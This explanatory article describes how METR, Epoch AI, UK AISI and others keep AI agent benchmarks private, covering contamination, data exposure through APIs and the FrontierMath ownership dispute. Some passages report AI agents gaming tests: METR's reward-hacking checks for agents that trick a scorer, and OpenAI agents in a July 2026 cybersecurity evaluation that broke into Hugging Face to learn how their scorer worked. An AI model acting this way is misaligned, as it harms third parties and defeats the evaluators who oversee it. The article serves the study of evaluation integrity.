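# Secret tests for AI agents: how independent evaluators and government institutes keep them and run them

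## Why tests for AI agents are kept secret, and who keeps them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. Given a goal, it opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. Companies that build agents publish the agents' scores on standard sets of tasks, and customers choose products partly by those scores. A score means little if the model learned from the tasks beforehand, so some organisations outside the AI companies write tasks that they do not publish. They include METR and Epoch AI, two American research non-profits; the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles for AI systems; and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each organisation decides who may see its tasks and who may run a model on them. The models tested are often not yet available to the public.

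### What a test contains

Suppose a custodian wants to know whether an agent can repair a small fault in a program. It prepares a task environment, the computer setting where the agent will work. Here, that is a virtual machine with a folder of files from an imaginary online bookshop. One file contains the code that calculates postage, and another contains notes on the shop's rules. The custodian gives the agent this instruction: "Customers say they are paying postage on orders over £50. Find the fault and fix it." It also gives the agent three tools, for reading files, changing files and running commands.

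The last part is the scorer, a short program that the agent cannot see. It runs the repaired code on a dozen orders and returns a pass only if every charge is right. One order comes to exactly £50, and another drops from £55 to £48 after a discount. The rule for both is in the notes (postage is free from £50 upwards, counted after discounts), so an agent that never opens the notes will probably fail.

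Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of such a run from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and what the tools returned, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. The difference matters because an agent can say it has fixed the postage but leave the file unchanged. The guide also points out that any such test measures both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the task. Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators run each task several times. A task suite is a set of tasks that together produce one measurement.

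### How tests leak

If the custodian puts the bookshop task and the repaired file on the web, they may end up in training data, because AI companies collect web pages in bulk to train their models. A model trained on that page may write the correct line about discounts without opening the notes, and the scorer will pass it. The score then overstates what the model can do. This problem, caused by test material reaching the training data, is called contamination.

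AI models have trained on material from SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of coding agents. OpenAI released the test, which consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects, in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on it. The company had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall. For some tasks, all three reproduced either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to write out the fix, including the line numbers. The audit shows that all three models had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI published examples and no overall rate, so it doesn't show how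 much of any score this explains.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checks for leaked test items in four public base models, meaning models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing past its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model produced the whole question and the whole reference answer word for word, and neither appeared in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a public set of short programming problems, including a misspelling ("examble") from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

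The researchers then marked every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. This method is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of the recited items anyway, so its real ability presumably lies between the two figures.

Agents show traces of the same thing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a suite of command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses. In one music task, for example, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the scorer checks, but ranges for choral voices are textbook knowledge, so this is much weaker evidence than a copied misspelling. Still, the finding matters for the bookshop example,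 because hiding the scorer during a run doesn't protect the test if the scorer's contents were already in the training data.

An agent with web access may be able to find a test's answers even if it was never trained on them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a public test of web research spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can find them while searching during the test.

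A private task can also leak when its custodian uses it to test somebody else's model. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, called this indirect data leaking and tried to measure it for the first year of ChatGPT. Of the 255 research papers they reviewed, 212 had evaluated OpenAI's models, and 90 of those had done so through the ordinary ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on what people typed there, but not on what they sent through its API, which lets other programs send requests to the models. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that the researchers in those 90 studies gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Many samples came with instructions on how to do the task, and some with the correct answers.

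Those figures describe how much material was exposed to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of it OpenAI later trained on, and Balloccu and colleagues did not claim to know. This uncertainty is a problem for a custodian, which cannot establish after exposure that a task is still clean.

### What the developer receives

In a run of the bookshop task, the custodian starts the task environment on its own machine. The model is closed, meaning that its developer does not release the weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up the model. It therefore runs on servers the developer controls, and outsiders reach it through the API.

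The harness runs on the custodian's machine, so it begins by sending the developer's server the instruction about postage and a description of the three tools. The server runs the model and returns its reply, a request to read the shop's notes. The harness opens that file and sends back its text, normally with the whole conversation so far, because the model needs all of it to choose its next step. The model's next reply requests the postage code, which the harness also sends. After about ten such exchanges, the model returns a corrected file, the harness saves it, and the scorer runs on the custodian's machine.

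By this point the developer's server has received the instruction, the notes, the faulty code and the output of every command, and it has produced a solution. The custodian has withheld only the scorer and its own reference answer. A developer that kept its logs would have nearly the same transcript as the custodian for every run of the task, without the verdict.

Encrypting the connection protects test prompts from eavesdroppers in transit, but the developer's server must decrypt them before the model can process the text. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) state in *Double Blind Evals* that testing through a developer's API exposes the prompts to the developer in plain text. The leak they worry about could be accidental, with test prompts ending up in a later training run.

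A custodian can choose when to use its secret tasks on a model that is already on the market. It has much less choice with pre-deployment access, where a developer lets outsiders test a model before release, because the testing window is short and the model may still be changing. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, UK AISI asks developers for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also asks for the ability to switch off other safeguards, so that it can measure what the model is able to do. Testers who work this way send their most sensitive material to a company's servers.

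Three arrangements can help keep a test secret from the developer whose model is being tested. The developer can promise zero data retention, meaning it will not store the prompts and outputs that pass through its servers. It can give the test's custodian a copy of the model's weights to run on the custodian's own machines. Or the two sides can load the model and the test into a secure enclave, a processor area that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

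The second remedy is readily available for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but barely available for closed ones. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading company's weights to protect a benchmark. They describe a first trial of the enclave on a proprietary model, but most custodians still have to rely on the promise, which an outsider cannot verify. Many of these researchers work at Google or at OpenMined, whose software runs the enclave trial, so they have some interest in the promise looking weak. Their point about plain text does not depend on that interest, because it follows from how an API works.

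### Who keeps the tasks, and why

Non-profit evaluators such as METR keep their tasks secret so that they can compare, for example, this year's agents with those of two years ago, which works only if neither generation has trained on the tasks. METR also has to protect developers' secrets, because they show it models they have not announced. According to METR (2026), only the researchers on a project know about an unreleased model, while METR's own tasks circulate more widely among its staff, and much of that work eventually becomes public.

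Organisations that publish benchmarks and rankings have a more commercial worry, which is that their results will stop distinguishing between models if everyone can train for the tests. (These organisations overlap with the evaluators; Epoch AI does both kinds of work.) MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps a reserve of safety-test prompts that no model had processed before the enclave trial. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that 60% of the weight rests on private test sets or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The gap between the leading model and the best one classed as open-weight grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 took this as a sign that earlier scores had been inflated. That may be right, but the new index also gives much more weight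 to practical agent work, and the open models may be worse at that.

Government institutes also worry about contamination, but they worry more that their test material could be misused. UK AISI tests whether models can help with chemical and biological misuse or with cyberattacks. Writing a realistic task of that kind takes detailed knowledge of how an attack would work and who might attempt it, and the institute also learns which tricks get past a model's safeguards. This material would be dangerous if it got out, even if no AI company trained on it. A good question about making a pathogen more dangerous has to stay secret even after the test is retired, whereas a mathematics problem can be published once models have mastered it. The institute also wants to tell developers enough for them to trust a result and fix a problem, without revealing its full testing method.

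### Five questions about a secret test

Whatever the reason for keeping a test secret, outsiders cannot inspect it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a paper that proposes a sealed examination for AI models, acknowledges that closed benchmarks delay overfitting, the tuning of a model to a particular test. But it also says that researchers who cannot see the tasks struggle to interpret why a score changed, and that a developer can still try many versions of a model in private and announce only the best result. Readers who see a score from a secret test therefore have questions to ask its custodian.

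The custodian's staff can see the tasks, and perhaps so can the people who wrote them or paid for them. The developer's servers also receive most of the content, unless the custodian has one of the stronger remedies.

Faults in secret tests are harder for outsiders to find than faults in public ones, and even public tests that have been reviewed can be faulty. Three engineers independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, before its release. When OpenAI later re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models kept failing, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls for every leaderboard to have an audit trail that includes audit results, any requirements that the tests assume without stating, checks for leakage, and a second score on the tasks that remain after cleaning. A custodian of private tasks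 could publish most of this without revealing the tasks.

Tests for AI agents stay useful for a limited time; OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months. Secrecy slows contamination but does not delay saturation, the point at which the best models solve so much of a test suite that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The model a custodian tests may not be the one the developer releases. The UK institute has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer means to release. It says that how similar the two need to be is an open scientific question.

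Developers grant pre-deployment access voluntarily and can attach terms that limit who may publish the results. Governments also have their own reasons for withholding them. UK AISI, for example, was still working out how to share findings that touch on national security, even with the company whose model it had tested.

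## METR: how a private task suite is guarded

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, most of its money comes from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models.

METR is best known for a chart of models' time horizons. If a model has a two-hour time horizon, METR expects it to succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The chart compares models released over several years. Newer models would have had more chances to train on any leaked tasks, so a leak would make progress look faster than it was.

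### What METR holds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, using 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplies most of the longer tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR bought some of them from outside contributors. Most of HCAST is unpublished, but METR has released a few examples. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one that requires the agent to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without letting duplicates through. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and the work takes a human expert 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to METR's data. Marcus thinks METR's graph rests on a flawed premise, but he judged the published examples, the only ones he could see, to be of high quality.

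RE-Bench is a smaller set of hard machine-learning research problems, and METR gives human experts eight hours on each. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the set so that most experts would make some progress in that time, without necessarily finishing. The problems are public, but METR keeps the solutions in compressed files so that web scrapers are less likely to collect them. It asks people not to train models on the set, except when developing tests for dangerous capabilities, and to report any uncompressed solutions they find online.

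The third set, SWAA, contains 66 tasks, each a single step of a developer's work that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them for the 2025 paper because early models such as GPT-2 failed every longer task, and it has not published them. One of the paper's authors has said that Anthropic's model Claude wrote many of them, so Anthropic's servers presumably produced the text of those tasks before METR tested any model on them.

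In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the suite had since grown to 228 tasks, with all the additions coming from HCAST. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on the newer TH2 tasks, which concern the abilities a model would need to speed up AI research. Some of these tasks would take a person far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

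The same update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A task like this is easier to guard in one respect, because METR's own staff grade the answers and there is no scoring program or reference solution that could leak. A model could still be trained on the question.

### Four privacy labels

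METR attaches a privacy label to each HCAST task. The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains the labels. The table gives the contributor's definitions and the doubts that remain under each label.

| Label | What it means | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| fully_private | Only METR has seen and used the task | The task's author may have reused the idea, or a stranger may have written a very similar task |
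| public_problem | The task is online but the solution is not | Someone may have posted a solution that METR has not found |
| public_solution | The task and the solution are both online | A model that passes may be recalling the solution |
| easy_to_memorize | The solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorise | A pass is weaker evidence still |

All four labels are qualified with "as far as we know". The contributor's own task has the strictest label, and the contributor points out that METR could not have discovered or prevented a breach of it. A task writer could use the same idea in another project and later post the answer. Someone else could then put a short summary of that answer online, where an AI company may collect it. The contributor did none of this, but was uneasy that METR had to take their word for it.

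People outside METR know even the tasks with the strictest label. The contributor had to recruit a playtester, who worked through the task to show how long it takes. METR also pays skilled people to make timed attempts at most of its tasks, usually with the same instructions that the agents receive. Each of these human baselines improves the measurement but adds someone who could describe the task to others.

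METR's own tests also do not count as exposure under the labels, although each run on a closed model sends the task to the developer's servers. A task can therefore stay "fully private" through hundreds of runs on several companies' models if none of those companies keeps what it receives.

The strongest guarantee that a model has not trained on a task is that somebody wrote the task after the model was finished. The contributor wrote the HCAST task in April 2024, so no model built before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, can have trained on it. For GPT-4o and later models, METR again relies on the label.

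### The trend on private tasks alone

METR publishes its results task by task, so the contributor could check whether the less private tasks accounted for the trend in the chart. The contributor repeated the analysis to estimate when models would complete a month-long task half the time. With tasks of every privacy label included, the reconstruction gave a date before 2030 on the trend across all models, and before 2028 on the trend since GPT-4o. If leaked solutions had helped the newer models, the private tasks alone should show slower progress and a later date.

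At first they seemed to show that. Using only the fully private HCAST tasks, the contributor got a date of mid-2039 from the longer trend and mid-2032 from the shorter one, but wasn't sure how much of the change came from having so few tasks. A delay of about ten years would have been a serious problem for METR. One of the paper's authors replied that if the results were that sensitive to privacy, METR would have to rethink its tasks and its analysis.

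The author suspected a different cause. The contributor had dropped every task outside HCAST, assuming that METR could not have kept the others very private. That removed SWAA, which METR had in fact kept private, and with it every task that takes a person less than a minute. The oldest models could not solve any of the remaining tasks, so they had no measurable time horizon, and the contributor had to leave three of them out. The trend line was then fit to about two years of models instead of six. METR had the same problem when it drew an early version of the chart from HCAST tasks alone. Projecting that version 12 months ahead gave a time horizon anywhere from 30 minutes to two years.

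The contributor agreed, restored the SWAA tasks and the three old models, and corrected the post. The new dates were mid-2030 on the longer trend and mid-2029 on the shorter one. The delay compared with the full set of tasks was now about half a year on one trend and two years on the other.

Another of the paper's authors calculated how much the original filter had reduced precision. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks. The uncertainty of an average grows with the square root of the reduction in data, and the square root of 170/32 is about 2.3. A trend line's slope also becomes less certain when the data cover a shorter period, and here the period was a third as long, which tripled the error. Together, these effects made the error bars about 6.9 times as wide as in the paper. When this author ran the filtered analysis on models from 2024 and 2025, the 80% range for the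 date when models could do month-long tasks extended from early 2026 to mid-2047. Restoring SWAA and RE-Bench brought the central date close to the paper's, though it was still much less certain.

METR was right that the 2039 date came from the filter. But the small number of private tasks also limits METR's defence, because a range from 2026 to 2047 can neither show nor rule out a modest effect of contamination. Both corrected dates are later than the dates from the full set, as expected if there was contamination, but noise could easily produce differences of that size. The exchange makes it unlikely that leaked tasks created most of the trend, though they may have made it somewhat steeper. It also covers only models released up to early 2025, and newer models have had longer to pick up whatever has leaked since.

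The exchange also suggests that other custodians could publish results and a privacy label for each task, as was done here without revealing what the other tasks contained. The contributor, an outsider, needed only that information to make a claim about contamination and to rerun the numbers after METR found the mistake in the claim.

### An evaluation from access to publication

METR describes how it tests models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results. Before testing an unreleased model, it sets up access controls and works out how the model's API behaves. METR (2026) explains the rules behind those controls in a security post from August. The rules sort METR's data into four levels, from least to most sensitive. The first level is published material. The second is unpublished results and transcripts from public models, along with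 the keys for running those models. The third is the output of private models, any model's hidden reasoning, and keys to models that lack their normal safeguards. The fourth is company secrets such as training methods and release dates.

METR restricts the top two levels to staff who need them and tries to keep the lower two convenient for all its researchers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR has a lot to protect in the top two.

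METR's four-level system mainly protects the developers. A transcript of a public model working on a private task reveals most of that task, but it belongs on the second-lowest level because the model is public. An unreleased model's answer belongs on a higher level, even if the question is public. METR calls its description of the system simplified, so it may have separate rules for the tasks.

For an open-weight model, METR next looks for a hosting provider that runs the model reliably and promises zero data retention, which METR requires for its private tasks. In principle, METR could run the model on its own machines and not need that promise, but it describes using a provider. A hosting company that doesn't train models has less reason to keep the tasks than a developer, which is often the company making the promise when the model is closed.

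METR then tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool the model cannot call properly. Using a separate set reduces the risk of tuning the harness to the main test tasks, which could inflate the score, but it does not stop a provider from keeping the tasks it receives. For some models, METR uses Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex as the harness, so a developer has also written the software that opens the task's files on METR's side.

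The main measurement comes from a larger test set. METR runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart some of them because its own systems fail or a task needs fixing, so the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Because each task is repeated, the provider receives every private task at least six times. A provider that broke its promise could learn from several attempts at each task, some of them probably successful.

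After the runs, METR checks for reward hacking, which means getting a pass by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. In the bookshop example, an agent might make the scorer report success without correcting the postage. METR searches the transcripts for suspicious keywords, has language models flag others, and looks through runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. These checks protect the accuracy of the result, but the language models have to read the transcripts to flag them. If the models run on a company's servers, METR is sending the private tasks outside again and needs a retention promise from that company too.

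The last step is publication. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record, because it lacks the staff to test every model. In mid-2026, for example, the page had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The policy does not commit METR to publishing a result for a model that its developer never releases.

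METR can enforce some of these protections itself. It decides which of its staff see a task, keeps the scorers and reference solutions on its own side, and chooses what to publish. Once a task's text reaches another company's server, METR depends on that company's promise of zero data retention, and none of METR's later checks would reveal a breach. The reward-hacking review might catch an agent that reproduces a hidden answer, but a model that had trained on the task could also solve it well and leave a transcript that looks like a skilled model's.

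### Two security incidents in 2026

Outsiders can also try to break in. METR's security post describes two such incidents from the first half of 2026, which METR regards as near misses.

In March, someone stole one of METR's API keys, a password that lets a program use a company's models at the key owner's expense. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud machine and controlling them through a web app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled it and left the app open to the internet for several days. The thief used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR.

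METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a great deal of computing, and tests of unreleased models had accustomed its staff to strange error messages. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. The key gave access only to public models, not to METR's task files. METR's internal barriers also limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to the two upper levels of data.

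The incident in May came closer to METR's unpublished work. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers search its public systems for weaknesses over a sustained period. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript website, and a bug made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation data there. METR had intended the database only for data from less sensitive models, but some data from the third level had ended up in it by mistake.

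An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR had taken that part of the site offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

Calif, METR's security consultant, checked METR's findings on the March theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* covers both incidents but draws on METR's disclosure, so it adds no separate confirmation. METR also showed its post to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made what it calls minor wording changes in response. Still, METR's account is more credible because it volunteered details that make it look careless, including the restored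 fault.

The May incident is the more worrying one for private tasks. METR's rules depended on people putting each piece of data in the right place, and they had put some of it in the wrong place. The database held unpublished evaluation data, which can reveal a task even when the task's own files are safe elsewhere.

METR has since moved its public websites into an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake on a public page should no longer expose private data. It has tightened its rules on keeping METR passwords or data on personal machines, and its researchers now need a security review before they put an app online. It has added spending alerts to keys where it can, made its credentials expire sooner, and begun logging more database activity. It has also hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time security engineer. These changes protect only against theft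 from METR's own systems.

The agent taking a test can also threaten the test's secrets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the agents were mainly after information on how their test's scorer worked. In response, METR began checking its own evaluations for similar behaviour, and by the end of August an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A search for attacks on third parties would miss an agent that went after METR's own scorer, so METR would have to catch that in the reward-hacking review.

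## Epoch AI's FrontierMath: a private test that its sponsor owned

METR decides who sees its tasks, but Epoch AI gave up some control over who sees FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, because OpenAI paid for the set and owned its core problems.

Research mathematicians wrote the problems, most of which remain unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. The model may run short Python programs while it works on a problem. It then submits a small piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number, for a scorer to check. Epoch limits each attempt to a million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes.

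FrontierMath is closer to an exam than to the bookshop task, since it has no files to explore and nothing to repair. But after a public dispute in January 2025, Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them, in more detail than custodians usually give.

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 originally held 300 problems, and in 2025 Epoch added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. It has published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4. A revision in June 2026, mostly to correct errors, left 338 problems in all.

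### What OpenAI paid for

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible sponsors and reached an agreement with OpenAI. It later described the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to name the sponsor publicly.

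Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI ran this test without Epoch's involvement.

The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions, so a reader could still have thought that o3 had been scored on a test its developer had never seen.

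Many of the mathematicians didn't know either. More than 60 had contributed problems under agreements to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a forum post cited by The Decoder. Epoch had told some that an AI company was paying, but didn't name the company.

The forum post drew wide attention in January 2025, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a reply. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Epoch could not disclose the partnership until around the o3 launch and should have negotiated harder. In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch acknowledged that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch kept OpenAI's name from the public, but not why so many contributors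 did not know that an AI company was involved.

### A holdout with the questions handed over

Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch had a separate holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing this set, so the safeguard Besiroglu cited was not yet ready to use. Glazer believed OpenAI's result, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set.

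Glazer expected to test o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch's January statement described a weaker arrangement, with 50 problems that were not yet final and that OpenAI would own like the rest. OpenAI would receive the questions, and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. Other AI companies would receive neither the questions nor the solutions unless OpenAI agreed in writing.

Anyone who has the questions can try to answer them, an objection the economist Paul Romer raised within days. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, or even pay the people who wrote the problems for their solutions. The cost would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the 50 problems took a specialist three days, the whole set would take 150 days of work.

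OpenAI could also benefit from the problem statements without solving the problems. It could commission practice problems that use the same techniques, or run a model on a problem many times and treat the most common answer as probably correct. If Epoch withheld the statements too, OpenAI couldn't do either before the first test.

Withholding the solutions still helps, because OpenAI cannot score its own models on those 50 problems until it has worked out the answers, and the answers cannot accidentally get from OpenAI's copy into its training data. The holdout therefore protects fairly well against mistakes but poorly against a company that intends to cheat.

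### The promise not to train

Some critics worried about more than o3's score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a forum discussion, includes the complaint that some contributors who cared about AI safety would have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access. They had not meant to help a company build more capable models.

OpenAI could use the problems to guide development without training on them. A developer that can run a test at will can try a change to its model, check the score, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat, a process researchers call hill climbing. If Epoch alone held the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would get one score per release, which is far less useful for choosing between designs. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered training and did not mention hill climbing.

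Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further than the agreement, saying publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders had no way to check this, and even if true, it answers the objection only for those two models, not for later ones.

Several people urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had kept its word, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Although a breach would have been hard to detect, a written contract would still have given Epoch a clearer legal claim if, for instance, a whistleblower had revealed one.

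Epoch defended itself partly by pointing to OpenAI's own interests. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests, and Glazer thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. Romer thought this was naive. He argued that scientists have reason to be honest because being caught lying ends their careers. But in a market where one company may take nearly everything, people only have to believe a false claim until the company secures the lead, because customers will by then have nowhere else to go.

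Romer's argument gives a reason to distrust OpenAI's word, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did later test the released o3, and reported a lower score than OpenAI had announced. This was still not the test Glazer had wanted, because OpenAI already had the problem statements.

### Testing for an unfair advantage

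By early 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to all but 53 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. Withholding the statements as well as the solutions improves on the arrangement that Romer criticised, but Epoch does this only in Tier 4, the newest and smallest part of the test.

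The held-out problems also help show whether OpenAI's models benefited from the company's copy of Tier 4. If they had, they should do better on the 28 problems OpenAI holds than on the 20 it does not, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is no evidence of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of OpenAI's group and 55% of the held-out group.

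These results are evidence against a large advantage, but they don't rule out a small one. The comparison is only fair if the two groups are equally difficult, and OpenAI's 28 problems may be harder. Scores for Google's and Anthropic's models would help check this, since neither company has access to either group. If their models showed the same gap, difficulty would probably explain it.

In Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Epoch says the difference is not statistically significant. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way, and the true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of 25 points. Because OpenAI has the problem statements for both groups, the comparison can detect a benefit from having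 the solutions but not from having seen the questions.

### Tests for other companies

Epoch has been more open about later deals. In July 2025, xAI paid it to evaluate the Grok 4 model and gave it computing credits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses both and says that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, with connection errors affecting 8 of the 48 problems. xAI's funding still creates a conflict of interest, but readers could see it disclosed next to the score, unlike with o3 in December 2024.

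Keeping the problems from a developer during a test is harder. In 2026, Epoch tested a Google system for mathematical research on Tier 4, and the system solved 23 of 48 problems. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. This arrangement stopped the developers from helping the system or studying the questions during the test, but Google's servers still had to process every question.

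The same applies to the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI. When the API kept timing out, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the held-out questions to OpenAI's servers, so their secrecy now also depends on what the company does with that data. Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers had exposed a large amount of test material through the same website in ChatGPT's first year.

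Because DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, Epoch didn't have to use the developer's servers and ran it on a separate hosting service, Fireworks, for data security. The service produced so many errors that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made the score less precise.

### Newer benchmarks that need less secrecy

Epoch has also begun to build tests that a leak would damage less. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch makes the questions public and keeps only the verifiers private. These are programs that check whether a proposed solution works.

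Epoch alone owns this benchmark, which it developed with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It sells access to the verifiers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* promises to offer everyone access on the same basis, with no exclusive access. A buyer whose system solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reported at the full launch in July 2026 that OpenAI was the only buyer, and Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, which includes updates up to September, still lists no other buyer.

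OpenAI therefore has an advantage over its rivals again, but this time they can buy the same access. OpenAI can also tune its models repeatedly against the verifiers to raise their scores. Such tuning does less damage to this benchmark than to an exam, because a system tuned until it solves an open problem has still solved it. That reasoning would not satisfy contributors who object to helping OpenAI improve its models at all, but Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

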